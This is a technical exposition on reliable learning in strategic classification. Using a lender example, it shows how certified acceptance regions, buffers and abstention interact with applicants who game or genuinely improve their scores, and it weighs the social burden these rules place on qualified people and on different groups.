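If the surviving rules disagree about a report outside $P$, the learner has to defer it. Sometimes this affects no one, because anyone who starts at that report can reach $P$ and moves there.

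### The largest region of certified acceptances

Accepted reports do attract movers, so the learner has to consider everyone who could have made them. Let $V$ be the version space and let

$$C^+=\{x : h(x)=1\ \text{for all } h\in V\}$$

be the original features that are certain to be positive. As before, $R^{-1}(z)$ is the set of originals from which an agent could reach the report $z$. Now define

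$$P^*=\{z : R^{-1}(z)\subseteq C^+\}.$$

Let $P^*$ be the set of reports that only agents certain to be positive can make. If the learner accepts exactly the reports in $P^*$, all its acceptances are correct. No learner that certifies every acceptance can accept a report outside $P^*$.

Every agent who is accepted started in $C^+$, where the true rule accepts them, so the acceptances are correct. The same reasoning applies under the stability and incentive-aware losses, which set the same condition for an acceptance.

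To see that the region is the largest, suppose a learner accepts a set $P$ containing a report $z$ outside $P^*$. Then some agent could reach $z$ from original features $x$ that at least one surviving rule refuses. This agent will enter $P$, either at $z$ or at an accepted report that is easier to reach. If the rule that refuses $x$ is the true one, the learner has accepted an agent it should have refused. The learner cannot rule this out from the data, so it cannot certify all its acceptances.

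Adding reports to the accepted set never causes anyone to be rejected. So $P^*$ accepts everyone who would be accepted under at least one region whose acceptances are all certified.

Nobody seems to have published this argument for a version space and agents who respond rationally. The nearest result is in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022). In their model, a bank picks criteria from a finite list, and each agent satisfies whichever of the chosen criteria is easiest for them. Satisfying a criterion makes some agents truly qualified but not others. The algorithm starts with the whole list and repeatedly removes any criterion that some agent would choose without becoming qualified, until no such criterion is left. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the remaining criteria accept as many qualified people as possible without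 accepting anyone unqualified. These criteria are also optimal for each person separately, in the same sense as $P^*$.

Their algorithm requires knowing who is qualified. A learner with only a version space can run it on every possible set of original features by treating anyone whom at least one surviving rule rejects as unqualified. If all changes are gaming, the algorithm then removes exactly the reports that these people can reach, leaving $P^*$.

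Two further results in the same paper show how this differs from an average guarantee. If the bank has only a random sample of agents, it can run the algorithm on the sample, but some wrong acceptances may remain in the population. With 20 criteria, a sample of about 1,700 agents is enough to keep wrong acceptances to at most 1% of the population with 95% confidence. Finding the best criteria is easier when the bank allows no wrong acceptances, and becomes NP-hard when it tolerates up to $k$ of them.

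It also excludes some rules with zero strategic loss, such as accepting only $x_3$ in Zhang and Conitzer's example with three sets of features. A learner cannot certify these acceptances, because its data contain nobody who started at $x_3$ and the example's hypothesis class allows every labelling. Some surviving rule therefore rejects $x_3$, and $P^*$ is empty.

### Accepting from 67

In the running example, $P^*$ begins at 67, and the stability and incentive-aware certificates also start accepting there. If the lender accepts from 67 and refuses up to 58, applicants respond as follows.

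| Original score | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or less | unchanged | certified refusal |
| 59 to 61 | unchanged | deferred |
| 62 to 66 | 67 | certified acceptance |
| 67 or more | unchanged | certified acceptance |

Someone at 61 could only reach 66, so they stay at 61. The lender defers people at 59, 60 and 61, but it would have to defer them even if nobody could change their score, so gaming doesn't reduce its coverage. Under the incentive-aware assumption, the same published rule leaves eight original scores without a decision, because the qualified people from 62 to 66 are assumed to stay where they are.

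The five points from 62 to 67 are a buffer, and qualified applicants who start inside it must make an effort to be accepted. Moving a boundary outwards by the agents' reach is a common step in this field when the learner knows or has estimated the true rule. The certificate requires the lender to start from the edge of the certain region instead of its best estimate. If the lender added five points to the middle of the gap in its records, 60, it would accept from 65 and let in people who started at 60 and 61. Some of them would default if the true threshold were 61 or 62.

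Full coverage depends on qualified people making the move. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) points out that when a rule gives people a reason to alter their features, its accuracy may rise or fall if they don't respond optimally. In the lender example, an applicant at 64 who doesn't move up is deferred. This lowers coverage but cannot make an acceptance wrong, because the acceptance rule accounts for every move an applicant could make, rational or not.

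The running example assumes that indifferent agents move. If they stay put instead, the acceptances also remain correct, but the lender defers the person at 62. A lender that knew indifferent agents stay put could accept from 66, and everyone from 62 up would again be accepted. A lender that does not know what they do should assume that they move.

The buffer also relies on agents being unable to chain moves. Suppose instead that reach is transitive and an agent at $x$ can get to some $z$ in $P^*$. Then everyone who can reach $x$ can also reach $z$, so they are all certain positives, and $x$ is already in $P^*$. So no one outside $P^*$ can move into it, including qualified people in the buffer. For example, if applicants were limited by time rather than cost and could add another five points every few months, they could eventually reach any score, and the lender could not certify any acceptances.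 The five points must therefore be the most that an applicant can gain in total before the lender's decision.

### Qualified people who cannot reach the region

Even without chains of moves, a buffer can shut out people who are certain to be qualified. Suppose each person can reach any point in a ball of radius $r$ around them. A report is in $P^*$ if the ball around it fits inside $C^+$, so a certain positive can reach $P^*$ only if some ball of radius $r$ inside $C^+$ contains them. Everyone in $C^+$ passes this test if its boundary is straight, but if the boundary has a corner, people near the tip fail.

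Corners arise even when every candidate rule is a straight line. Suppose a lender scores people on two features, with all straight lines as its hypothesis class. Its records contain one repayer, at a point $T$, and defaulters who spread over an angle of 60 degrees as seen from $T$. A new applicant is certain to repay if no line has $T$ on one side and the applicant and all the defaulters on the other. This happens when $T$ lies on a straight path from the applicant into the area the defaulters span. Such applicants fill a wedge that has its tip at $T$ and opens away from the defaulters, with sides at 30 degrees to its axis. Adding repayers inside the wedge would not change it.

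A report on the axis at a distance $u$ from the tip is $u\sin\varphi$ away from each side, where $\varphi$ is the half-angle. For the lender to accept it, this has to be at least $r$. The region $P^*$ is therefore a wedge of the same shape whose tip is a distance $r/\sin\varphi$ further along the axis. Applicants on the axis cannot reach it if their distance $t$ from the original tip satisfies

$$t<r\left(\frac{1}{\sin\varphi}-1\right).$$

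With $\varphi=30°$ and $r=1$, the new tip is at distance 2, so everyone on the axis within 1 of the old tip is shut out. This cutoff distance rises to 4.8 for a half-angle of 10 degrees and falls to 0.015 for 80 degrees. As records accumulate on both sides of the true line, the corners of the certain region flatten and the loss shrinks. If the true rule has a corner, for example because repayment requires passing two linear tests, more data cannot remove that corner.

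*Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) studies people who face several linear tests. It describes a "conservative defense" that accepts as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. This defense accepts more qualified people when the tests are given one after another than when they are given all at once, because people can adjust their features between tests.

*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that no published rule can accept the people near the tip without letting in their neighbours. Under any rule, the people who get in are those within reach of at least one accepted report, so they fill a union of balls of radius $r$. Such a union cannot have an outward corner or bulge outwards more sharply than a circle of radius $r$. A single straight boundary avoids the problem because agents' responses only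 shift it. The lender with two features loses coverage because it does not know which straight line is the true one.

The same obstacle can arise with one feature. Suppose a subsidised loan is meant for people who score from 60 to 68, and everyone knows this rule. Agents can move 5 points up or down, so each report could come from eleven scores, of which at most nine are eligible. Every report could therefore come from an ineligible person, and the lender cannot certify any acceptance. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct an extreme case in which each qualified person has an unqualified neighbour just below and just above them. Some rule classifies everyone correctly by their original features, but once people respond, no published rule is more accurate than refusing everybody.

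*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a version of this problem on a manipulation graph. An agent at the hub is qualified, while agents at the many neighbouring nodes are unqualified but can move to the hub. If the learner accepts reports at the hub, the neighbours will move there and be accepted. If it accepts reports at a neighbour's node, that neighbour will stay and be accepted. The learner therefore cannot accept the qualified agent without also accepting an unqualified one.

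Applicants near the tip of the wedge cannot reach $P^*$, so they report their original features. Every surviving rule accepts those features, so the lender can be certain that these applicants would repay. But if the lender announced that it accepts such reports, people outside the wedge would change their features to match, and the lender could no longer be certain. The same would happen if a human reviewer accepted all these deferred cases and applicants found out.

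### Certifying only the reports above the cut-off

A lender can avoid the buffer if it is willing to accept some people without a certificate. Suppose it accepts scores of 62 and above. Each extra point takes effort or money, so applicants who raise their scores stop at exactly 62. Anyone who shows a 63 or more has not raised their score, and every surviving threshold accepts them. The lender can certify these acceptances, but not those at 62.

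The same inference works for several features. Shen and colleagues derive the best response to a linear rule and find that agents who move end up exactly on the boundary, so everyone beyond it is showing their original features. If features vary continuously, hardly anyone starts on the boundary, so nearly everyone there has moved.

A report on the boundary is hard to interpret because the learner can compute the direction in which the agent may have moved but can't be sure how far (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020, *The Strategic Perceptron*). In the paper's example, agents can move by half a unit, and the current rule accepts every point whose first coordinate is at least 0. A qualified agent starts on the boundary at $(0,-1)$ and an unqualified one moves there from $(-0.5,-1)$, so their reports are identical. The classic perceptron algorithm, which treats reports as true positions,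 can switch between two rules forever in this example, even though some rule classifies all the agents correctly.

How much the learner can infer depends on what it assumes about agents' motives. Chen, Liu and Podimata's *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* allows agents to have almost any goal as long as they stay within a known distance of their original features. If that distance is 5 points and an applicant shows a 70 to a lender with a cut-off of 62, the learner can infer only that the applicant started between 65 and 75 and would have shown between 60 and 80 under any other cut-off. If the learner instead assumes that applicants move only to get accepted, and no further than necessary, it can infer that this applicant started at exactly 70, because one who had moved would have stopped at 62.

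Unlike the buffer, accepting from 62 does not require qualified people to raise their scores, and it lets the lender certify reports above 62 without knowing how far agents can move. If agents could move by 7 points instead of 5, people from 55 and 56 would also report 62, but nobody would move past it.

The drawback is that the lender has to keep lending to everyone who shows a 62. If it deferred them, accepted reports would start at 63 and the movers would stop there instead. So it knowingly lends to applicants whose original scores were 57 or 58, who will certainly default, along with others who may. Its certified acceptances cover original scores from 63 up, and its certified refusals cover those up to 56. This leaves six scores, 57 to 62, without a certified decision, compared with three under the buffer.

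The certificates can also fail when people move further than they need to. If someone at 58 climbs to 63 just to be safe, they get a certificate and then default. People might also overshoot because their only available step is worth several points, or because they are aiming at an old rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers learners that keep their current rule secret, so that agents respond to a weighted combination of earlier ones. If the lender quietly lowered its cut-off from 65 to 62 and applicants still aimed for 65, those who started at 60 and 61 would show a 65 and receive certificates, even if the true threshold is 62.

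Any worthwhile benefit attached to the certificate has the same effect on every mover at once. In the running example, acceptance is worth 2 and each point costs 0.4. Suppose certified borrowers also get a slightly lower interest rate, worth 0.5. Going from 62 to 63 then costs 0.4 and brings 0.5, so no one stops at 62 any more. People will also move further, because six points cost 2.4 and acceptance with a certificate is worth 2.5. Everyone who starts between 57 and 62 therefore moves to 63 and gets a certificate, including the people at 57 and 58, who are certain to default.

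Once people want the certificate for itself, they will change their reports to get certified, just as they do to get accepted, so the learner needs a buffer again. Even with a buffer, the learner must count every benefit that comes with acceptance when it calculates how far agents will move. If borrowers accepted at 67 or above also get the lower rate, applicants will move by up to six points, so a person at 61 can reach 67 and be accepted.

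### The premises, and a reach of seven points

The lender's certificates do not all depend on the same premises, so the table shows what each one needs to be correct. The refusals column applies whichever of the two cut-offs the lender publishes.

| Premise | Acceptance from 67, with a buffer | Acceptance above a cut-off of 62 | Refusal up to 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule is in the hypothesis class | needed | needed | needed |
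| The training records are accurate and show original features | needed | needed | needed |
| Moving never makes a qualified person unqualified | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Nobody moves by more than 5 points | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Nobody moves further than acceptance requires | not needed | needed | not needed |
| Nobody moves to a refused report | not needed | not needed | needed |

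The certified acceptances from 67 would still be correct if some of the climbing were real improvement. The assumption that every change is gaming matters for the proof that $P^*$ is the largest region, because a lender whose applicants really improve could accept more reports.

The effect of errors in the training records depends on the kind of error. Suppose every past borrower had already gained five points before the bureau recorded the score. The true threshold would then lie between 54 and 57 instead of between 59 and 62. The certified acceptances would still be right, but the lender would certify refusals for people at 57 and 58, even though they would all have repaid.

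The table leaves out the premise that deferral brings no benefit because these certificates are correct without it, but the premise does affect coverage. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who move through a series of levels, as in a career. Acceptance promotes them, refusal demotes them, and abstention leaves them where they are. Weaker agents may then put in effort only to avoid demotion, while stronger ones aim for promotion. If deferral were worth five points of effort to the lender's applicants, those from 54 to 58 would move up to 59. The lender could then certify refusals only for people who start at 53 or less, and a reviewer could no longer assume that an applicant scoring 59 had started there.

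The lender's premise about reach is the one most likely to be wrong, because the lender has to estimate how far applicants can raise their scores. Suppose applicants can gain up to 7 points, but the lender assumes 5 and accepts scores of 67 and above. People who start at 60 or 61 can now get in. If the true threshold is 62, both groups default. If it is 61, only those from 60 do, and if it is 59 or 60, neither does. They all show exactly 67, the same score as the qualified people who climbed from the buffer, so they receive the same certificate. To be certain that everyone it accepted was qualified, the lender would have had to accept only scores of 69 and above.

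Overestimating how many points applicants can gain is less serious than underestimating it. If the lender assumes 7 points and accepts from 69, but applicants can gain only 5, every certificate is still correct. People at 62 and 63 can't reach 69, so the lender defers them although they would repay.

When reach differs between applicants, both problems occur together. The lender has to set the buffer for the applicant who can move furthest, and those who can move less may not gain enough to clear it. If some applicants can gain 5 points and others only 2, the lender must accept only scores of 67 or higher, so it defers applicants at 62, 63 and 64 who can gain only 2.

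## Abstention as part of the game, and who bears the cost

The lender abstains because its records leave some scores in dispute. But abstaining also changes what applicants do. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu examine this effect in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, which they call the first study of abstention in strategic classification. Their learner has a fixed classifier $f$ and chooses only a function $r$, which is 1 where it issues the decision and 0 where it abstains. Each mistake costs the learner 1, and each abstention costs it $c$, for example in a reviewer's time. An agent with original features $x$ picks the report $z$ that maximises

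$$f(z)\,r(z)-\gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(z,x).$$

Deferral is therefore worth no more to the agent than refusal.

### Abstaining with a fixed classifier

For any classifier, population and cost $c$, the best abstention rule leaves the learner at least as well off as never abstaining, because never abstaining is one of the rules the learner can choose. The theorem therefore doesn't show how large the gain is.

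If nobody games, the learner should abstain wherever its expected loss from deciding is above $c$. A second theorem shows that gaming may require changing this rule only where $f$ gives a positive decision. The learner can keep the rule everywhere else, because nobody changes their report to get a negative decision.

Alkarmi and colleagues consider a case where original features are uniform between $-2$ and $2$, people above 0 are qualified, and $f$ accepts anyone at 0 or above. Moving costs $\gamma$ times the squared distance, so agents can move by at most $K=1/\sqrt\gamma$. Suppose $K=1$. Without abstention, everyone from $-1$ to 0 moves to 0 and is accepted. These unqualified people are a quarter of the population, so the loss is 0.25.

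Now suppose the learner abstains on all reports between $-1$ and 1. An agent has to report at least 1 to be accepted, which only people above 0 can do. Qualified people between 0 and 1 move to 1, and the learner accepts them. People between $-1$ and 0 stay put, and the learner abstains. If each abstention costs 0.2, the loss is a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that this is the best rule among those that abstain within some distance of the boundary on both sides.

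But the learner could also reduce the loss to zero without abstaining, by raising the acceptance threshold from 0 to 1. The same qualified people would move to 1, and the classifier would correctly refuse everyone below 0. The gain from abstention in this example therefore depends on the classifier being fixed.

Even with the fixed classifier, the loss of 0.05 is avoidable. Refusals below 0 are certain to be right here, so by the second theorem the learner has no reason to abstain on them. If it abstains only between 0 and 1, the loss is again zero. Nobody reports anything in that range, so the learner never abstains, and the rule has the same effect as a buffer. Abstention does more than a higher cut-off only when the learner is unsure of some people's labels, as the lender is between 59 and 61.

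Alkarmi and colleagues also ask whether abstention deters gaming, and measure how far unqualified people move, averaged over the whole population. Abstention reliably deters gaming only if moving is hard enough. With $K=1$ and a small penalty for abstaining, it reduces the average from 0.125 to zero. With $K=3$, it raises the average from 0.5 to 0.625. Without abstention, all unqualified people move to 0. The best two-sided rule abstains all the way up to 2, which only unqualified people above $-1$ can reach, so half as many people game, but they move much further.

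These averages leave out qualified people. With $K=1$, no qualified person has to move when the learner never abstains. When it abstains up to 1, everyone between 0 and 1 has to move, and their average movement is 0.125, the same as that of the unqualified people when the learner never abstains. Abstention therefore shifts the same total effort from unqualified people to qualified ones.

### What qualified people pay

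Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average over qualified people of the lowest cost at which they could get accepted:

$$B_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{z:\,f(z)=1}c(x,z)\,\Big|\,y=1\Bigr].$$

The definition counts this cost even for people who would not pay it, so it does not depend on whether they respond optimally.

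Suppose the true threshold in the running example is 62 and there is one repayer at each score from 62 to 100. A cut-off of 62 has no social burden. The buffer raises the cut-off to 67, and at 0.4 per point, the repayers at 62 to 66 incur costs of 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 to reach it. The average over all 39 repayers is only 0.15, but the whole cost falls on these five. Acceptance is worth 2, so the person at 62 ends up no better off than if they had been refused.

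Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general when raising one's apparent chance of being qualified takes more effort the further one goes, and lowering it takes none. Every rule is then equivalent to a cut-off on that chance. As the cut-off rises, accuracy after people respond increases up to some point $\tau^*$ and then decreases, while the social burden never falls. Any rule that beats the best non-strategic rule on accuracy must therefore impose a higher burden. They suggest that institutions choose a cut-off between the best non-strategic one and $\tau^*$, depending on how much each error matters and who bears the burden.

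A lender that wants to certify all its acceptances does not have this choice. It may even have to set its cut-off above $\tau^*$, where lowering it would be better for both sides. If the true threshold is 59, the most accurate cut-off is 64, but the lender doesn't know this and accepts from 67. It needs the extra three points to be certain, and they disadvantage applicants as well as the lender. More records near the boundary would reduce this margin. The lender could instead accept from 62 and certify only higher scores, as described earlier, which spares everyone from 62 up but lets in people who will default.

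### Groups that start lower or can move less

The burden also differs between groups. Milli and colleagues define the social gap as one group's burden minus another's. They prove that if qualified people in one group tend to look less qualified than those in the other, then under a mild condition on costs, that group bears the larger burden and the gap grows as the cut-off rises. They also prove that if both groups start from the same features but every change costs one group $\kappa$ times as much, the gap is $\kappa-1$ times the other group's burden. Doubling one group's costs therefore doubles its burden.

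In a set of 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, across the whole range, which satisfies the first condition. With a constant cost per point, raising the cut-off always widened the gap in cost between the two groups. The data don't include what a point costs anyone, so the size of that gap depends on the assumed cost.

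A common fairness test, which checks whether a rule accepts the same share of qualified people in each group, would miss this. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that passing the test does not guarantee a small gap in burden. For example, if everyone can gain 5 points, the lender's buffer accepts every applicant who starts at 62 or above, so any two groups whose qualified members all start in that range pass the test. But if most of one group's repayers start between 62 and 66 and most of the other's start above 67, the first group does nearly all the climbing.

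If some groups can raise their scores further than others, some qualified people are also refused. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a learner that knows both groups' manipulation costs and true thresholds but must publish one rule for everyone. Suppose a lender's applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 62, and one group can gain 5 points and the other only 2. A cut-off of 67 would be perfect for the first group and 64 for the second. At 65, the lender wrongly accepts people in the first group at 60 and 61, and wrongly refuses people in the second at 62.

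Hu and colleagues prove that every rule worth considering errs only by wrongly accepting people in the low-cost group and wrongly refusing people in the high-cost group. With linear costs, this also holds for any number of features. The full buffer avoids the wrong acceptances but defers people at 62, 63 and 64 who can gain only 2 points, all of whom are in the high-cost group.

Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the high-cost group's costs can hurt everyone except the learner. In their example, features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is 0.4 for the low-cost group and 0.3 for the high-cost group. Without a subsidy, the learner's best cut-off is 0.398, which classifies the high-cost group perfectly but accepts unqualified low-cost people between 0.272 and 0.4. If the learner can offer a subsidy, it pays 44% of the high-cost group's costs and raises the cut-off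 to 0.546. The higher cut-off excludes qualified high-cost people between 0.3 and 0.348, and those who still have to move pay more than before, despite the subsidy. The low-cost group loses its undeserved acceptances and has to move further to reach the cut-off.

The lender with a full buffer would not cause this harm. Its cut-off already allows for the applicants who can move furthest, so it can help the others gain up to 5 points without raising the cut-off. People at 62, 63 and 64 would then reach 67.

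Another option is to shorten the longest reach by auditing features that people can fake, as in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026). If the learner detects a fake with probability $p$ and the agent then loses $\Delta$, the audit adds $p\Delta$ to the expected cost of gaming. Suppose the lender detects 40% of raised scores and the only penalty is losing the loan. The audit then adds 0.8 to the cost, which leaves 1.2 for raising the score, enough for 3 points instead of 5. The lender could accept from 65, provided that applicants weigh the risk as the model assumes.

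However, qualified people have to raise their scores to cross the buffer, so 40% of them would also lose their loan under this audit. An audit that only restores the original score would avoid this, because the lender can safely accept someone it knows to have started at 62. Audits can also accuse honest applicants by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when audits are just strong enough to deter gaming. They also show that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare detection with severe penalties, while a social planner prefers the opposite.

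### Uneven abstention

Abstention can affect groups unequally even if nobody games the classifier. Ordinary selective classifiers abstain when their confidence is low, and *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that this can widen differences in accuracy between groups while improving average accuracy. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), this happens because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, and accuracy may even fall for the groups where it is already lowest.

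A reliable learner does not have this problem with accuracy, because all its certified decisions are correct in every group if the premises hold, but groups differ in coverage. Suppose the lender uses separate thresholds for employees and the self-employed, with 1,000 records for employees and 50 for the self-employed. By the earlier bound of $2/(m+1)$ for threshold rules without gaming, the learner abstains on at most 0.2% of employees but on up to about 4% of the self-employed. The range of disputed scores is also wider for the self-employed, so their buffer tends to start higher. They wait for a reviewer more often and have to earn more points to avoid review.

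### When people want the human reviewer

The analysis so far assumes that deferral is worth nothing to applicants. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, give reason to doubt this. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems with randomly assigned features. Having a human make the final decision raised the chance that someone chose a system by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10%. A right to human review after a rejection added 16 points, and this effect was no larger for systems that made more mistakes. These are stated preferences, and in practice people may not put much effort into getting a reviewer. But they suggest that many applicants would prefer deferral to refusal.

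Suppose deferral is worth 0.5 to the lender's applicants, a quarter as much as acceptance. Someone at 58 will then move to 59, at a cost of 0.4, to get deferred. The people at 62 and 63 will no longer climb to 67, because the loan's value minus the cost of climbing is less than the 0.5 that deferral is worth. The last column of the table assumes one applicant at each score.

| Value of deferral | Cut-off | Refused | Deferred | Accepted | Points gained by people from 62 up |
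|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 58 or less | 59 to 61 | 62 or more | 15 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 57 or less | 58 to 63 | 64 or more | 6 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 57 or less | 58 to 61 | 62 or more | 6 |

The decision columns show original scores. With the old cut-off, the number of deferred scores doubles. But the lender can lower its cut-off to 65, because someone at 61 would have to pay 1.6 to reach it and would rather see the reviewer. The lender therefore needs a smaller buffer when applicants find deferral pleasant. The risk is that an applicant at 61 who places no value on human review will still climb to 65, get accepted, and perhaps default.

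The value of deferral also depends on how good the reviewer is. If the reviewer always identifies who will repay, applicants who will repay value deferral nearly as much as acceptance, and future defaulters gain nothing from it. Future defaulters at 60 and 61 then behave as they did before, so the lender has to go back to 67. Repayers from 62 to 66 no longer have to raise their scores to clear the buffer, because the reviewer will accept them where they are. But the reviewer now handles eight scores instead of three, and must rely on evidence that applicants cannot game.

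Some experimental evidence suggests that the prospect of review changes behaviour before any review takes place. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), participants ranked schools under an assignment method that can reward misreporting preferences. A right to appeal made them better off, but only 40% of the gain came from appeals that overturned an assignment, and the rest came from changes in what participants did earlier. The experiment had no classifier, but it supports the idea that people have less reason to game a system if they expect a later review to correct a wrong outcome.

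Reviewers have limited time, however. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models deferred cases as a queue, so the cost of another deferral depends on how many cases are already waiting. A long queue would also make deferral less attractive to applicants. How far someone will go to be deferred would then depend on what others do, and the learner could no longer work out each person's reach separately. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case in which one agent's gaming imposes costs on the rest. If those costs are symmetric between each pair of agents and have a suitable shape, there is exactly one equilibrium, and a learner that knows the costs can compute it efficiently.

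Abstention also has a value in the multi-level model of Huang and colleagues, because the agent keeps their level and its reward. If the classifier puts the probability that someone meets the level's standard at $\eta$, it abstains with probability $4\eta(1-\eta)$. It therefore always abstains at $\eta=0.5$, while at $\eta=0.9$ it abstains 36% of the time, promotes the person 58% of the time and demotes them 6% of the time.

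Gaming takes less effort than improvement in this model, so an agent who looks only one step ahead always games. But real ability carries over to the next test, minus some decay, while an agent who games has to do it again each time. Huang and colleagues prove that if standards rise gradually, an agent who never games spends most of their time near the top level. One who never improves loses all real ability and stays around a lower level, unless the top standard is low enough to game. If the steps are small enough, an agent who never games also does at least as well in the long run. This condition fails if gaming takes far less effort than improvement or the rewards are very large.

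In the simulations, a unit of gaming cost 0.75 and a unit of improvement cost 0.80, so gaming had only a small cost advantage. Changing how readily the classifier abstained had only mild effects, which suggests that the spacing of the levels matters more. The theorems compare agents who commit to one kind of effort and look one step ahead. How an agent who plans further ahead would behave is still an open question, although in one simulation such an agent often chose more improvement than gaming.

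## When agents improve instead of gaming

The lender needs a buffer against gaming because a future defaulter who raises her score from 57 to 62 will still default. Suppose instead that every point an applicant gains reflects real improvement, for example because she pays off expensive debt or learns to manage her money. Under the true-label loss, a decision is then correct if it matches the true label of the report, so the lender does not need to know what score anyone started with.

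If the lender accepts exactly those reports that every rule in the version space accepts, then every acceptance is correct without a buffer. The true rule is in the version space, so anyone with such a report is qualified by the time the lender decides, however far they have moved.

In the running example, the lender accepts applicants who score 62 or higher. Applicants who start between 57 and 61 raise their score to 62 and become creditworthy under all four possible thresholds. Applicants at 56 or below cannot reach 62, so their scores stay the same and fall below all four thresholds. No one is left with a score between 59 and 61, so the lender defers no one.

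Full coverage still depends on how far applicants can raise their scores. If they could gain only 2 points, someone at 59 would remain among the disputed scores, and the lender would have to defer them. But the lender now needs to know only that people can gain at least 3 points, and a mistake about this reduces coverage without making any certificate false. Under gaming, it had to know the most that anyone could gain, and a mistake could make certificates false.

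### Zero error from a finite sample

*PAC Learning with Improvements* builds a theory of learning on this observation. As under gaming, agents move only to get accepted. Let $M_f(x)$ be the set of reports that an agent with original features $x$ may end up with under the published rule $f$, and let $h^*$ be the true rule. The loss for this agent is

$$\ell(f;x)=\max_{z\in M_f(x)}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(z)\neq h^*(z)\bigr].$$

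Because of the maximum, an agent who can reach several accepted reports counts as an error if the true rule rejects any of them. A move can also make an agent less qualified. For example, an athlete who builds strength to satisfy the published rule may lose the endurance that actually matters.

Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, people can move by up to $r$, and the learner uses the lowest positive score in its records as the cut-off. If people could not move, about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ records would keep the error to at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If people improve, the same number of records keeps the error to at most $\varepsilon-r$, or zero if $r$ is at least $\varepsilon$. With $r=0.05$, about 60 records are enough for zero error with 95% confidence. No finite number of records would guarantee zero error if people could not move.

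The remaining 5% risk affects only coverage. An unlucky sample can set the cut-off too high for some qualified people to reach, but it cannot cause a wrong acceptance.

Attias and colleagues prove a similar result for linear rules through the centre of a sphere, when people are spread evenly over its surface and can move by an angle $r$. Two such rules disagree about a share of the population equal to the angle between them divided by $\pi$. In $d$ dimensions, a sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/r$ (up to logarithmic factors) therefore probably eliminates every rule at an angle of more than $r$ from the true one. Every qualified person can then move to a point that all the remaining rules accept. The region that they all accept can have corners, like the wedge that excluded qualified people under gaming. When agents improve instead, the learner accepts the whole region, so people in it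 near a corner don't have to move.

Zero error is possible even if the true rule can be any labelling whatever. Take a graph with $n$ possible sets of features, and let the learner accept only those it has seen with a positive label. A qualified agent whose features are missing from the sample can still move to a neighbouring node that is in it. If every positive node has at least $q$ positive neighbours, a random sample of order

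$$\frac{n\,(\log n+\log(1/\delta))}{q+1}$$

gives zero error with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 nodes and $q=99$, about 100 labelled cases are enough for 95% confidence, although the learner never sees a label for at least 900 nodes. It does not know $q$, however, and how it could tell that it has seen enough is an open question.

This loss does not count two drawbacks of a cautious rule. If the true threshold is 59, applicants from 59 to 61 are already qualified but still have to climb to 62. Applicants from 54 to 56 could have become qualified by climbing to 59, 60 or 61, but a cut-off of 62 gives them no reason to try. Attias and colleagues define a second loss for such missed improvement. They show that in the graph model a large enough sample brings both losses to zero, and that the sample can be smaller if people who could improve have many positive neighbours.

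### When improvement makes learning harder

If agents improve instead of gaming, a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. It is unnecessary if every loan applicant can change their features to any values. The learner then needs data on only one borrower who repaid, and can accept only applicants with that borrower's features. Everyone else adopts those features and becomes qualified, however complex the hypothesis class is. Under gaming, the same rule would accept every applicant who would default.

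To see why it is not sufficient, suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1. People from ¼ to ¾ are qualified, except at a single unknown score $b$ in that range. People in this middle half cannot move, while everyone else can move to any score. The records will almost certainly not include $b$. If the learner accepts much of the middle, it is likely to accept $b$ too, and in the worst case everyone in the outer half moves to $b$ and remains unqualified. If it accepts little of the middle, it rejects many qualified people who cannot move. Attias and colleagues show that the expected error is at least 25% for any sample size.

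To certify its acceptances, a learner can accept only the scores it has seen with a positive label. People outside the middle half move to those scores and become qualified, so every acceptance is correct. But the learner has to defer nearly everyone in the middle half.

In a similar example with shorter moves, the same class is learnable under gaming but not under improvement. Under improvement, some qualified people whom the rule rejects move to the one bad score and lose their qualification. Under gaming, they would have stayed qualified, so accepting them would have been correct. Both examples rely on agents choosing the worst accepted report within reach, which real applicants have no particular reason to do.

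### Experiments with cautious classifiers

Attias and colleagues also tested cautious classifiers on one synthetic dataset and three real ones, which cover whether adults earn more than $50,000, whether students pass online courses, and whether law students pass. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each full dataset and treated its output as the truth, because they needed a true label for every combination of features that someone might move to. A small neural network trained on 70% of the records decided whom to accept. People in the other 30% who were rejected could change certain features by a limited amount to get accepted.

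| Dataset | Records | Network's accuracy before anyone moves | Tree's accuracy on records left out of its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 30,162 | 84% | 81% |
| Online courses | 21,562 | 68% | 60% |
| Law school | 20,798 | 90% | 84% |
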